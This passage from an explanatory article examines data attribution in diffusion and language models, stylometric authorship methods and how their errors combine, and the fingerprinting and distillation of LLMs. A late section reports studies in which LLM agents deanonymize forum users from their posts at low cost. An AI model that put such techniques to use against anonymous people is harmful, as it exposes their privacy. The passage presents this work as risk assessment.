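Dai and Gifford addressed this by training 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits. For a set of 256 images and another of 1,024, they trained one model on the full set and one with each image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This shows that some decay occurs even without averaging, but the larger set had only about a thousand tiny greyscale images, far fewer than the datasets for which the practical conclusions matter.

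Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested larger training sets in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained pairs of models on sets of faces with no images in common, then generated from both with the same noise. With up to 100 images each, the models reproduced their own training pictures. With 100,000 each, they produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled any training picture. The researchers had replaced the entire training set and used single models, with no averaging. Different photographs of the same celebrity may have been in both sets, so the result is stronger evidence about individual images than about people.

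The models also agree more on the whole face than on its details. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) tested pairs of such models on images with very little noise, where only fine detail was left to correct. Even with 10,000 or more training images, the similarity between the two models' corrections fell as low as 0.55 to 0.60, where 1 means the corrections point in the same direction.

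Much of the agreement between the models' pictures depends on shared noise. Many diffusion models start from random noise and add more at every step of generation. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reused the face models of Kadkhodaie and colleagues and varied the two kinds of noise separately. The average similarity between pictures was 0.91 when the models shared the added noise and 0.02 when they didn't, while the starting noise hardly mattered. With shared noise, even two models trained on separate sets of 500 butterfly pictures produced very similar results, so close agreement doesn't always require a large training set.

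Dai and Gifford reuse the original noise as well, because otherwise every picture would change for reasons unrelated to the training data. But the shared noise can make two pictures alike in their broad layout even if the models have learned somewhat different things. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) showed that a simple linear formula predicts much of the agreement. The formula uses only the average picture in the training set and how pixel values vary together across the set. Two random halves of a large collection have almost the same averages, so they lead to similar pictures. When the researchers divided a collection into parts with different averages or variances, the models agreed much less.

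Attribution decay should therefore be strongest for sources that resemble the rest of the data. An artist whose work is unlike anything else in the collection has fewer substitutes, and her contribution may be subtle in ways that a pixel comparison barely detects. The semantic measure is meant to capture more of these subtleties, but it has the weaker fit.

### From thousands of images to billions

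Commercial generators train on up to about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble trained on. The 2024 version of the study extended its fitted line to 100 million images, which gave a radius of about 7. The researchers scaled every picture to 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 7 means a typical difference of about 1.6% per value, which would be hard to see. But this prediction is an extrapolation to a training set more than 600 times larger than any they tested.

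It also concerns the average picture, and a model may still produce exceptions. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that production models occasionally generate near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million, and *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) identified such copies for 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated prompts in Google's Imagen. The counterfactual radius could help find these exceptions, since a memorised picture should change a lot when its source is removed, unless duplicates remain under other names. However, this requires an ensemble with suitable codes and can't be done on an ordinary generator that is already trained.

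Prompts may matter even more. If a user asks for a picture in the style of a named painter, the model may rely mainly on a few hundred images whose captions contain that name, however many others it has seen. Dai and Gifford's text-prompted tests used only the celebrity photographs, so they provide little evidence about such requests. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) illustrated the result by suggesting that a model that has never seen a Picasso might still produce something that resembles one. This is possible, but the study didn't test it, and the example leaves open where the resemblance would come from.

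### Two sources that are each enough

In *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) put a similar case to Dai, asking whether a model could produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if its training data included none of Hockney's works. Dai called such scenarios speculative but said the model could do so if traces of the painting remained in the data. These might be parodies, or photographs with the painting in the background. Kaptur's commentary points out that a model can't render a specific painting it has no information about. Removing the painting's file doesn't remove that information if other pictures in the data reproduce the painting.

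Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an effect has two or more causes, each of which would have been enough without the others. Suppose that a training set contains a painting and a poster of it, and that a model can generate a recognisable version if it has seen either:

| Training data | Does the model generate the version? |
|---|---|
| Painting and poster | Yes |
| Painting only | Yes |
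| Poster only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

Removing only the painting or only the poster does not change the output. A leave-one-out test therefore finds neither influential, although the model would not produce this version if both were removed. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with the thousand web pages about the moon's diameter.

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece "didn't affect the output". In the example this is wrong, or at least uses "affect" unusually narrowly, because the test shows only that the painting wasn't necessary. Likewise, "unattributable" in Dai and Gifford's sense means only that no single unit was necessary. The false attribution rate has the same limitation, since it would count crediting the painting as an error if the poster alone was enough to keep the picture unchanged.

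Overdetermination is probably not rare. Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decay happens because the features a model relies on are repeated throughout its training data. If they are right, removing duplicates, which developers usually do to reduce memorisation, should also make pictures easier to attribute. The researchers haven't tested this. Exact duplicates are easier to remove than parodies or photographs of a gallery wall, which seldom carry a label linking them to the original.

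### Removing groups and dividing credit

One remedy is to remove several sources together, but the number of combinations soon grows too large to test them all. The 50,000 artworks in the largest art experiment came from 2,108 artists, who form 2.2 million pairs and about 1.6 billion groups of three. Testing only the groups that look promising takes less computation, but it will miss any that nobody thought of.

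A diffusion ensemble doesn't solve this problem. In the small example with four components, removing units 1 and 2 switches off A, B and C, so the ensemble also loses unit 4, which trained only B and C. Removing units 1 and 6 leaves no components. The codes protect the remaining units only when a single unit is removed, and the 2024 version of the study lists combined removals among the cases it doesn't cover. Researchers can still remove a group cleanly, such as all painters of one school, if they define it as a single unit before training.

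Dai and Gifford say that their main findings don't rule out attribution to groups or approximate attribution, and that these methods are valuable for many purposes. They add that refining the methods probably won't make it possible to attribute outputs to individual images, people or artists. Attributing a picture to the whole training set is always correct but not useful. Dai told Yavuz that without any of the artworks "the model wouldn't exist". A large enough group of artists therefore has an effect even if no single member does. *Data Counterfactuals*, a website about such what-if questions, connects them to collective action and to valuing data.

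Another approach is to divide the credit instead of looking for a necessary source. The best-known rule comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation. Imagine adding the sources to the training set one at a time, in some order, and noting how much each one adds to the result. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

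φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of sources that come before source i, and v is a score for what a model trained on a given set can do. In the example, let v be 1 if the model generates the recognisable version and 0 if it doesn't. The painting or the poster, whichever comes first, adds 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½, whereas the leave-one-out test gives both zero. If any one of a thousand pages is enough to teach a model the moon's diameter, each page gets a thousandth.

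An exact calculation needs a score for every possible subset of the data. Twenty sources have about a million subsets, and for 2,108 artists the number of subsets has 635 digits. Researchers can sample random orders of the sources instead, but each order of 2,108 artists takes 2,108 training runs, so 100 orders would take more than 210,000. Randomness in training would also make the result very noisy.

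The shares also depend on what counts as a source. If the poster's publisher adds a second poster and each image counts separately, each gets a third of the credit and the publisher's share rises from a half to two thirds. If each rights holder counts as one source, the publisher's share stays at a half. The shares depend on the choice of v too, because a score for resemblance to the painting would divide the credit differently from a score for picture quality. The Shapley value always distributes the whole effect, even when no single source was necessary. Because it is only a rule for dividing credit, a share of ½ doesn't mean that half of the picture came from the painting.

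### Whether text behaves the same way

Whether attribution decays in large language models is still an open question, according to MIT. Dai and Gifford think other kinds of model probably show the same decay, because redundancy is a property of the data rather than of the model. The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives this some support, since their retrained models could still complete many of the deleted sequences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test while pretraining a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, removing all exact copies of 1,000 memorised sequences. The model could still reproduce a significant share of them.

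*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models trained on a particular sequence with otherwise similar models that weren't. It suggests that a model may rebuild a memorised text from what it has learned about language in general, instead of storing it in a separate place. That would help explain why deleting one copy often has little effect on the output. But the best models also memorised some sequences that were quite unlike the rest of their training data, and those may have no substitute source.

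None of these experiments removed one source at a time from training sets of increasing size, so they don't measure attribution decay. The method would also need some adjustment for text. Researchers can fix the randomness in a language model's sampling, just as they fix the noise for a picture, but a slight change in probability may still replace one word, which can change everything after it. Comparing the probabilities that the models trained with and without the source assign to the original text would be more stable than comparing the texts they generate.

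Removing a whole group of texts can have little effect, as it did with the facts that Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out. It can also have a drastic effect, as it did with the worked examples in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic tests.

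## How stylometry identifies authors and how often it errs

Stylometrists can measure their error rate on texts by known authors, but no single rate describes the field. The rate depends heavily on how many candidates there are, how much of each candidate's writing is available, and whether the disputed text resembles the known ones in subject and genre.

### Counting "upon" in the Federalist Papers

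In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published 77 newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both later claimed to have written the same twelve. Sentence length couldn't settle the dispute, because Hamilton averaged 34.55 words per sentence and Madison 34.59.

Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, relied mainly on function words, such as "by", "to" and "upon", which do grammatical work and say little about the subject. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison about once in every six thousand. An essay of 2,000 words should therefore contain about six if Hamilton wrote it and a third of one if Madison did. If an author uses a word at a steady rate and λ is the expected count, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding it x times:

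P(x) = e^(−λ) λˣ / x!

Dividing Hamilton's probability by Madison's gives the likelihood ratio. The factorials cancel, and 6 divided by ⅓ is 18:

LR = 18ˣ × e^(−5.67)

| "Upon" in 2,000 words | Probability if Hamilton wrote it | Probability if Madison wrote it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 72% | 289 to 1 for Madison |
| 1 | 1.5% | 24% | 16 to 1 for Madison |
| 2 | 4.5% | 4.0% | about even |
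| 3 | 8.9% | 0.44% | 20 to 1 for Hamilton |
| 6 | 16% | 0.00014% | 118,000 to 1 for Hamilton |

The last figure is far too strong for six occurrences of one word. It comes from assuming that Madison's rate never changes, but he might have used "upon" more often in one essay than in another. Mosteller and Wallace therefore preferred the negative binomial distribution, which lets an author's rate vary from paper to paper. For one of Hamilton's known papers, the choice between the two distributions changed the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

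They combined 30 words by multiplying the likelihood ratios. Using the negative binomial and their main settings, they attributed all 98 papers of known authorship correctly, though they had estimated the word rates from those same papers. In a simpler analysis, they chose and weighted 20 words on half of the known papers and tested them on the other half. The gap between the two authors' average scores was 6.9 standard deviations on the first half and 4.5 on the second. "Upon" still distinguished the authors well, but words with more meaning, such as "innovation" and "vigor", lost most of their value. The method still attributed all 48 papers in the second half correctly.

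Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed essays. After several corrections, the odds were 80 to 1 for No. 55, 800 to 1 for No. 56 and higher for the others. They warned against taking the largest odds literally, because the calculation leaves out what they called "outrageous events", such as a blunder in the arithmetic or Madison heavily revising something Hamilton had drafted. They wrote that even thousands to one may be a bit extreme once such possibilities are counted.

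Editors can alter the evidence too. The newspaper version of No. 58 contained an "upon" that was dropped from the later book edition, and restoring it cuts the odds that Madison wrote the essay by a factor of about 16. *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* refers to nearly a thousand small changes to the text and questions how researchers chose the papers of known authorship for comparison.

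### Burrows's Delta and character sequences

The Federalist study took a great deal of work to distinguish between two writers. The literary scholar John Burrows later proposed a much simpler measure, Delta, that can rank any number of candidate authors. According to *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, he demonstrated it on verse by 25 English Restoration poets, using the 150 most frequent words in the whole collection.

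Raw frequencies would let the commonest words dominate, so Delta first converts each frequency into a z-score, which states how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average for the collection:

zᵢ = (fᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here fᵢ is the frequency of word i in one text, μᵢ is its average and σᵢ its standard deviation. Delta is then, as *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* defines it, the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of the disputed text and those of a candidate:

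Δ = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(disputed text) − zᵢ(candidate)|

Suppose "the" averages 60 occurrences per thousand words with a standard deviation of 10, and "upon" averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The disputed text has rates of 55 and 0, candidate A has 65 and 0.2, and candidate B has 57 and 3. In raw counts, B is closer to the disputed text, with a total difference of 5 against 10.2 for A. In z-scores, A differs by 1.0 and 0.2, which average to a Delta of 0.6, while B differs by 0.2 and 3.0, which average to 1.6. The text is attributed to A because its Delta is lower.

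Some candidate always has the lowest Delta, even when the true author is not among them, so the method suits only closed sets. *Explaining Delta* notes that the set of candidates is usually closed. A literary historian may have good reason to believe that theirs is, but someone investigating an anonymous email seldom does.

Character n-grams are short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation marks that can be counted instead of words. The first three-character sequences in "the quick" are "the", "he " and "e q". Such sequences capture word endings, spacing and punctuation as well as common words, and a misspelled word still shares most of its sequences with the correct one. They also work in languages written without spaces between words, such as Japanese. *Stylometry and forensic science* (Cammarota, Bozza and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2007 comparison of 39 markers of style in which sequences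 of two and three characters were the most accurate. Accuracy fell as the number of authors grew. Researchers have proposed more than a thousand markers and have not agreed on which are best.

How clearly stylometry identifies an author can depend on whether it counts words or character sequences. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (Suddaby and Ross, 2026) compared the novel with books by Mary Shelley, her husband Percy, her father William Godwin and others. When the researchers plotted the texts by their 300 most frequent words, *Frankenstein* was clearly closest to Mary Shelley's other novels. When they used the 1,500 most frequent three-character sequences, it was still far from Percy's work, but the plot didn't show clearly whether it was closer to her novels or to her father's.

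### How a topic can pass for a style

In both Hamilton's and Madison's papers, the word "war" appears between zero and about 15 times per thousand words, depending mostly on the paper's subject. If Hamilton's known papers had been about the army and Madison's about elections, a program could have learned to recognise Hamilton by "war". It would have done well on more papers of the same kind, but it would have attributed an essay by Madison on the army to Hamilton.

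A shared topic can therefore make the wrong person look guilty. For example, if a suspect has written many letters to the council about planning, they will share words like "boundary" and "permit" with an anonymous threat about a planning dispute, along with many character sequences from those words. If the comparison texts are other people's holiday emails, the suspect will look like by far the best match. Conversely, a guilty suspect whose only known writings are love letters may seem not to match at all.

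Genre has a similar effect. Suddaby and Ross found that Percy Shelley's essays differed so much from his novels that including them in his profile made the attribution tests less accurate. They left the essays out and kept his poetry as a separate profile. They also removed pronouns, which depend on who the characters are and whether one of them narrates. Mosteller and Wallace had also found that pronouns and auxiliary verbs were dangerously dependent on context.

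Published error rates often come from tests that are easier than real cases. Cammarota and colleagues report a warning that many studies use long texts similar in genre and topic, while investigators may have only a few short texts of different kinds. Topic can also inflate accuracy, as dates did in the membership tests. For example, a program can tell two journalists apart because one covers football.

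A fair test should include texts by the same author on different topics and texts by different authors on the same topic. Researchers can also hide the content words before comparing the texts.

### Comparing a suspect with impostors

Authorship verification starts with a single suspect and no rival candidates, so in the impostors method the analyst collects texts by other people to serve as rivals. A program then checks whether the disputed text is closer to the suspect's writing than to any of theirs, and repeats the check many times, each time with a different random selection of words or character sequences. The score is the share of rounds in which the suspect's writing is the closest. If the match depends on one favourite phrase, most selections will leave that phrase out, and the score will stay low.

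The impostors have to be plausible. If they write in another genre or dialect, or on other subjects, the suspect can be the closest match in nearly every round without having written the text. The method also cannot rule out a similar writer whom nobody thought to include, such as a sibling or a colleague with similar habits.

PAN is a series of digital text forensics contests in which researchers try their methods on the same problems. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) note in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* that the 2011, 2012, 2018 and 2019 rounds included attribution to one of several candidates. Juola reports in *Error Treatment in Forensic Authorship Attribution* that the 2015 round had 1,265 verification problems in several languages. A typical problem had one to five known texts and one disputed text, and texts averaged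 641 words.

The best system on the English problems had an AUC of 0.811, where guessing would give 0.5. Its c@1, an accuracy measure that gives partial credit for leaving hard problems unanswered, was 0.757. A system that answered every problem would get that score if it was wrong about a quarter of the time. But progress was quick, since eight entrants beat the previous year's runner-up.

LambdaG, the verification method that Barlow and colleagues used, limits the influence of topic by first replacing most content words with their part of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then builds a model of the suspect's grammar, which estimates how probable each token is given up to nine preceding tokens. When a long sequence is too rare, the model uses shorter ones.

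For comparison, the program builds 30 models from random sentences by other people, each with as many sentences as the suspect's model. For every token t in the disputed text, it calculates how much more probable the token is under the suspect's grammar Gₖ than under each reference grammar Gᵢ, and averages the logarithms:

λ(t) = (1/30) Σ log [P(t given the preceding tokens; Gₖ) / P(t given the preceding tokens; Gᵢ)]

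The text's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. If the suspect's model gives "over" a probability of 4% after "the N V" and the reference models give it 2%, that one token doubles the likelihood ratio. A pattern that everyone uses adds almost nothing to the score, however well it fits the suspect.

In neural methods, a network learns which features to use. It is trained on many texts by many authors to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts by the same person get similar lists. Two such systems, LUAR and STAR, compare embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. These systems need no list of function words, but it is harder to tell which features they rely on. If most authors in the training data keep to their own subjects, the network can easily do well by recognising subjects instead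 of style.

### From scores to evidence

A cosine similarity of 0.8 or a win in 80% of impostor rounds doesn't mean the suspect is 80% likely to be the author. Even LambdaG's score, which has the form of a likelihood ratio, greatly overstates the strength of the evidence. One pair of newspaper texts scored over 3,300, which would be a likelihood ratio above 10^3,300 if read as a power of ten.

The exaggeration arises because the method treats each token as new evidence. Someone who has written "over the N" once is likely to write it again, so the tenth occurrence is much weaker evidence than the first. If fifty tokens each double the ratio, together they multiply it by about a million billion, even though they may all reflect the same two or three habits.

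Analysts usually correct such scores by calibration, fitting a curve to pairs of texts by known authors. To check the result on further pairs, they use the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A method that always reports a ratio of 1 has a cost of exactly 1, so a higher cost means that a court would do better to ignore the evidence. Confident errors are expensive. A ratio of 100 adds only 0.014 to the first average if the same person wrote both texts, but adds 6.7 to the second if different people did. LambdaG's uncorrected scores cost more than 1 on all twelve collections in its original evaluation. Barlow and colleagues recalibrated it on these collections, some of which appear here:

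| Texts | Cllr after calibration |
|---|---|
| Chat logs | 0.219 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.302 |
| Blogs | 0.412 |
| Stack Exchange posts | 0.509 |
| Enron emails | 0.518 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.658 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.808 |
| Academic papers | 0.888 |

Results were best for the chat logs, although they were among the shortest texts, perhaps because people follow their own habits of spelling and phrasing when they chat. Academic papers are formal, and some of the paired papers were years apart. The Stack Exchange posts come closest to a fair test of the effect of topic, because they include posts by the same author on different subjects and by different authors on the same subject. The amount of text differs between the collections, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of genre.

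Barlow and colleagues varied text length separately. With office emails, the cost fell below 0.005 in some tests where the suspect's known writing was at least 3,500 tokens long. With text messages, the cost was above 0.9 when the disputed and known samples were only 100 tokens each, which makes the comparison almost useless. An analyst who has only one short threatening message is much closer to the 100-token case.

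Calibration can itself fail. With only 40 or 60 calibration problems, some results on emails and tweets had a cost above 1, probably because the curve fitted chance patterns in the small sample. So the researchers tried a fixed correction that needs no calibration pairs. They multiplied LambdaG's score by the share of tokens that occur only once in the disputed text, which shrinks the scores of repetitive texts more. This did better than the usual calibration in about 45% of tests, weighted by collection, and often did better on shorter texts. They have no mathematical proof for the correction and tested it only on English.

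Cammarota and colleagues found in 2024 that stylometry still largely lacked a coherent procedure for stating how strong its evidence is, although Mosteller and Wallace had offered one sixty years earlier. Ghatpande and colleagues have since applied likelihood ratios to Japanese, using two posts of about 1,000 characters from each of 2,287 bloggers. Their best combination of style counts and embeddings had a log-likelihood-ratio cost of 0.325 (lower is better). They chose each blogger's posts at random from the suitable ones, so some pairs probably share a subject, which may account for part of the method's success.

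### Whether errors multiply away

Juola, a computer scientist who works on authorship cases, made a more optimistic argument in a presentation at a symposium of NIST, the US standards agency. He reasoned that if one test is wrong 30% of the time, two independent tests have an error rate of 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and three have an error rate of 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). He had used four tests himself to link a pseudonymous detective novel to a famous author.

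Even with independent tests, these products give only how often all the tests are wrong together. An analyst who reports a result only when the tests agree needs to know how often an agreed result is wrong. Two yes-or-no tests agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the wrong one 9% of the time, so 9/58 of the agreed answers, or 15.5%, are wrong. With three tests, 7.3% of the agreed answers are wrong. If the analyst instead follows the majority of three, the error rate is 21.6%.

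The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because all the tests examine the same text. If an innocent suspect writes about the same subject as the true author, tests based on word counts, character counts and embeddings may all identify the wrong person. They may all miss the true author if an editor rewrote the disputed text. The word and character counts also overlap, since every "upon" raises the count for that word and for the sequences "upo" and "pon".

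Suppose that a quarter of all cases are misleading in some such way and that each test is wrong in 90% of them. In the other cases each test is wrong 10% of the time. The overall error rate is still 30%, and within each kind of case the tests are independent. The results are nevertheless very different:

| | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, tests independent | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
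| Agreed answer wrong, tests independent | 30% | 15.5% | 7.3% |
| All wrong, a quarter of cases misleading | 30% | 21% | 18.3% |
| Agreed answer wrong, a quarter of cases misleading | 30% | 25.6% | 25.1% |

More tests hardly help in the last row, since nearly all the agreed errors come from the misleading cases. The proportions are invented, but they show that a 30% error rate for each test is compatible with almost no gain from combining them. Measured over all cases, the chance that two tests with the same error rate p both fail is:

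P(both wrong) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

The correlation ρ between the two tests' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the tests always fail together. In the example it is 0.57. The separate error rates are not enough to calculate ρ, so the analyst has to run both tests on the same texts of known authorship and count how often both fail.

Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when there are many candidates. Tests that fail for unrelated reasons will tend to point to different people, so it means more if they all point to the same one out of twenty. But a misleading topic can still lead every test to the same wrong person.

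Dependence isn't always severe. From the correlations among their 30 words, Mosteller and Wallace concluded that the logarithm of the odds should shrink by about 9%. Odds of 1.2 million to 1 would become roughly 340,000 to 1, which leaves the conclusion intact. Ghatpande and colleagues point out that analysts may multiply likelihood ratios only when the evidence is independent. They combined their seven systems with logistic regression, which uses known pairs to set each system's weight relative to the others. Juola is right that combining methods can improve accuracy, but his figures are the best case. When two influence methods pick the same training document, their agreement may not be independent evidence either, since both may have started from the same gradients.

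### What language-model agents add

Until recently, the effort needed to search for candidates protected many anonymous writers. Language-model agents, which can search and use other tools by themselves, make that effort much smaller. Two studies from February 2026 tested how well agents can name authors, one mostly by style and the other mostly by what people reveal about themselves.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, used news articles and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their agent measured features such as word length, sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that occur only once, then gave the model these measurements and a description of the style. In the targeted test, half of the articles were by the authors the agent was looking for and half were by other people. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

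| Known articles per author | One target | Three targets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.674 | 0.312 |
| 200 | 0.801 | 0.551 |
| 500 | 0.827 | 0.595 |

With ten targets, the best score was 0.363. The measurements clearly helped. With 500 articles and one target, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.681 when it judged style without them. But few people other than journalists have published 500 articles, and journalists tend to return to the same subjects, so even a count of distinct words may partly reflect what a reporter covers.

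The agent did far worse when it had to find the candidates itself. Its first choice was right for 7.8% of articles when it had a database of authors and sample articles that the researchers had prepared. With only the web and the model's own knowledge, it identified nobody, mostly because its list of 20 candidates included the true author in just 1.2% of cases. The list included the author in 78.1% of cases with the database, but the agent found those candidates through keywords and similar content rather than style.

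Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified people mainly from the content of their posts. They studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web access, given a summary of each user's posts, correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

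An employer, a city and an unusual hobby can together identify one person, regardless of how they write, so identifying someone this way is little evidence that writing style is distinctive. Lermen and colleagues note that stylometry tries to control for topic, whereas their method uses it. In one of their experiments, the profiles contained only film reviews, and the system tried to match each person's reviews in one part of Reddit with those in another. At a setting where 90% of its identifications were right, it found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

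A likelihood ratio calibrated on style doesn't apply to a match based on biographical clues, which matters when someone presents such a match as evidence. These clues can be checked against records, but they can also be false or planted. Some of the summaries in the study could include remarks on writing style, and no experiment measured how much these contributed. The Hacker News users had chosen to link their accounts to their names, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay hidden.

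More candidates made the search harder, but only gradually. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts, again with 90% of identifications correct, their system found 68.3% of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. In these tests every person had an account in the pool. In an open set, where some don't, the share of correct identifications depends on π, the fraction of people who have a match at all:

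precision = π × recall / [π × recall + π × wrong matches + (1 − π) × false identifications]

Among people who have a match, recall is the share the system identifies correctly, and wrong matches are the share it matches to someone else. Among people who have no match, false identifications are the share it matches to anyone.

The researchers estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could find at least 9% of the matches with 90% precision. By their formula, that precision allows no more than about one false identification per million people without a match. They had tested about 5,000 such people, so the estimate depends on the system having falsely identified none of them at that setting. Zero errors in 5,000 trials are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%. At that rate, 10,000 searches would produce, on average, about six false identifications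 and fewer than 0.1 correct ones, so the precision would be below 2%.

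## Style as evidence of what a model was trained on

Stylometric methods can identify which person or language model wrote a text. Some accusers also argue that a model must have been trained on whatever its output resembles, such as a rival chatbot's answers or a painter's works. Resemblance is fairly easy to measure, but it is evidence of training only if models seldom produce output resembling sources they weren't trained on. There is little data on how often such resemblance occurs.

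### Recognising a model by its prose

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal is in the choice of words, since accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers removed all punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words. For example, GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on".

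Accuracy fell only to 91.4% when another language model paraphrased the answers, but to 58.1% when it summarized them. The researchers trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text, so these figures apply to an investigator who knows how the text was altered.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a simpler classifier and only 799 prompts to tell eight models apart. The classifier identified the right model for 81% of the original answers and 72% of full paraphrases. Accuracy fell to 56% when they also removed the opening and closing words, capitals, punctuation and formatting. With only 50 words of such text, it was between 22% and 27%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy also depended on the task. When the models had to rewrite something, which leaves little room for their own habits, a classifier trained on other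 prompts identified the model in only 36% of cases.

Classifiers have more trouble with new versions of a model than with new subjects. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained classifiers on text from the oldest of four versions in each of five model families and tested them on text from the later versions. Their method, ATLAS, learns a separate model of each family's writing and picks the family whose model gives the text the highest probability. It also limits how much any single token can affect that choice.

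| Test texts | Classifier from Sun and colleagues | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions and kinds of text as in training | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Newer versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| New kinds of text and newer versions | 65.3% | 74.3% |

All these tests use a fixed set of candidates that includes the true source. Sun and colleagues also tested what happens when the true source is missing, by adding Microsoft's Phi-4 to their five models and leaving out one model at a time. Without Grok among the candidates, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. GPT-4o came out seven months before Phi-4, so it can't have learned its style from Phi-4. More likely, Phi-4 was trained on a large amount of text written by other models. A resemblance between two models therefore doesn't show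 which influenced the other, or whether either did.

### From resemblance to accusation

Training one model on the answers of a stronger one is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most disputes are about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

Style can pass from one model to another when the second is trained on the first's output. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six public models whose developers had said which model they distilled. It chose among GPT, Claude and Gemini, and attributed 63.3% to 93.6% of each model's texts to the right family.

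They then applied ATLAS to models whose developers had reported no such teacher. Some of these developers also face accusations based on account records. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The two kinds of evidence agree only in part:

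| Model | Closest family | Did Anthropic accuse the developer in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | Claude (93.8% of texts) | Yes |
| Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 | Claude (85.2%) | Yes |
| GLM 5.2 | Claude (84.7%) | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT (90.6%) | Yes |

Ko and colleagues don't conclude that any of these models was distilled, but the mismatches don't refute Anthropic's accusation. Account records can show that someone collected Claude's answers, but not which model trained on them. DeepSeek could have used such answers for a narrow skill such as coding, which might hardly affect its ordinary prose. The records also come from a competitor, and outsiders have to rely on its reading of them. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation in June against operators linked to Alibaba. ATLAS didn't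 classify Alibaba's Qwen models, so there is no stylistic result to compare with this accusation.

The percentages in the table are weaker evidence than they look. With three candidate families, every model must be closest to one of them. If models that never trained on Claude's answers were closest to Claude a third of the time, a match with Claude would multiply the odds that a model had trained on those answers by at most three. A match on 94% of texts adds little, because a slight general leaning towards Claude's style may show in almost every text.

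ATLAS partly guards against accidental matches by also measuring the share of texts that none of the three family models explains better than a language model with no such training. This share was 68% for Falcon3-7B and 75% for Granite-3.0-8B, neither of which has any reported link to the three families, but at most 0.4% for the recent models. A purely accidental match therefore seems less likely. Still, two small models from 2024 are a weak control group. Even if the test wrongly linked 78% of unrelated models to one of the families, it would correctly find no link for both of these about one time in twenty.

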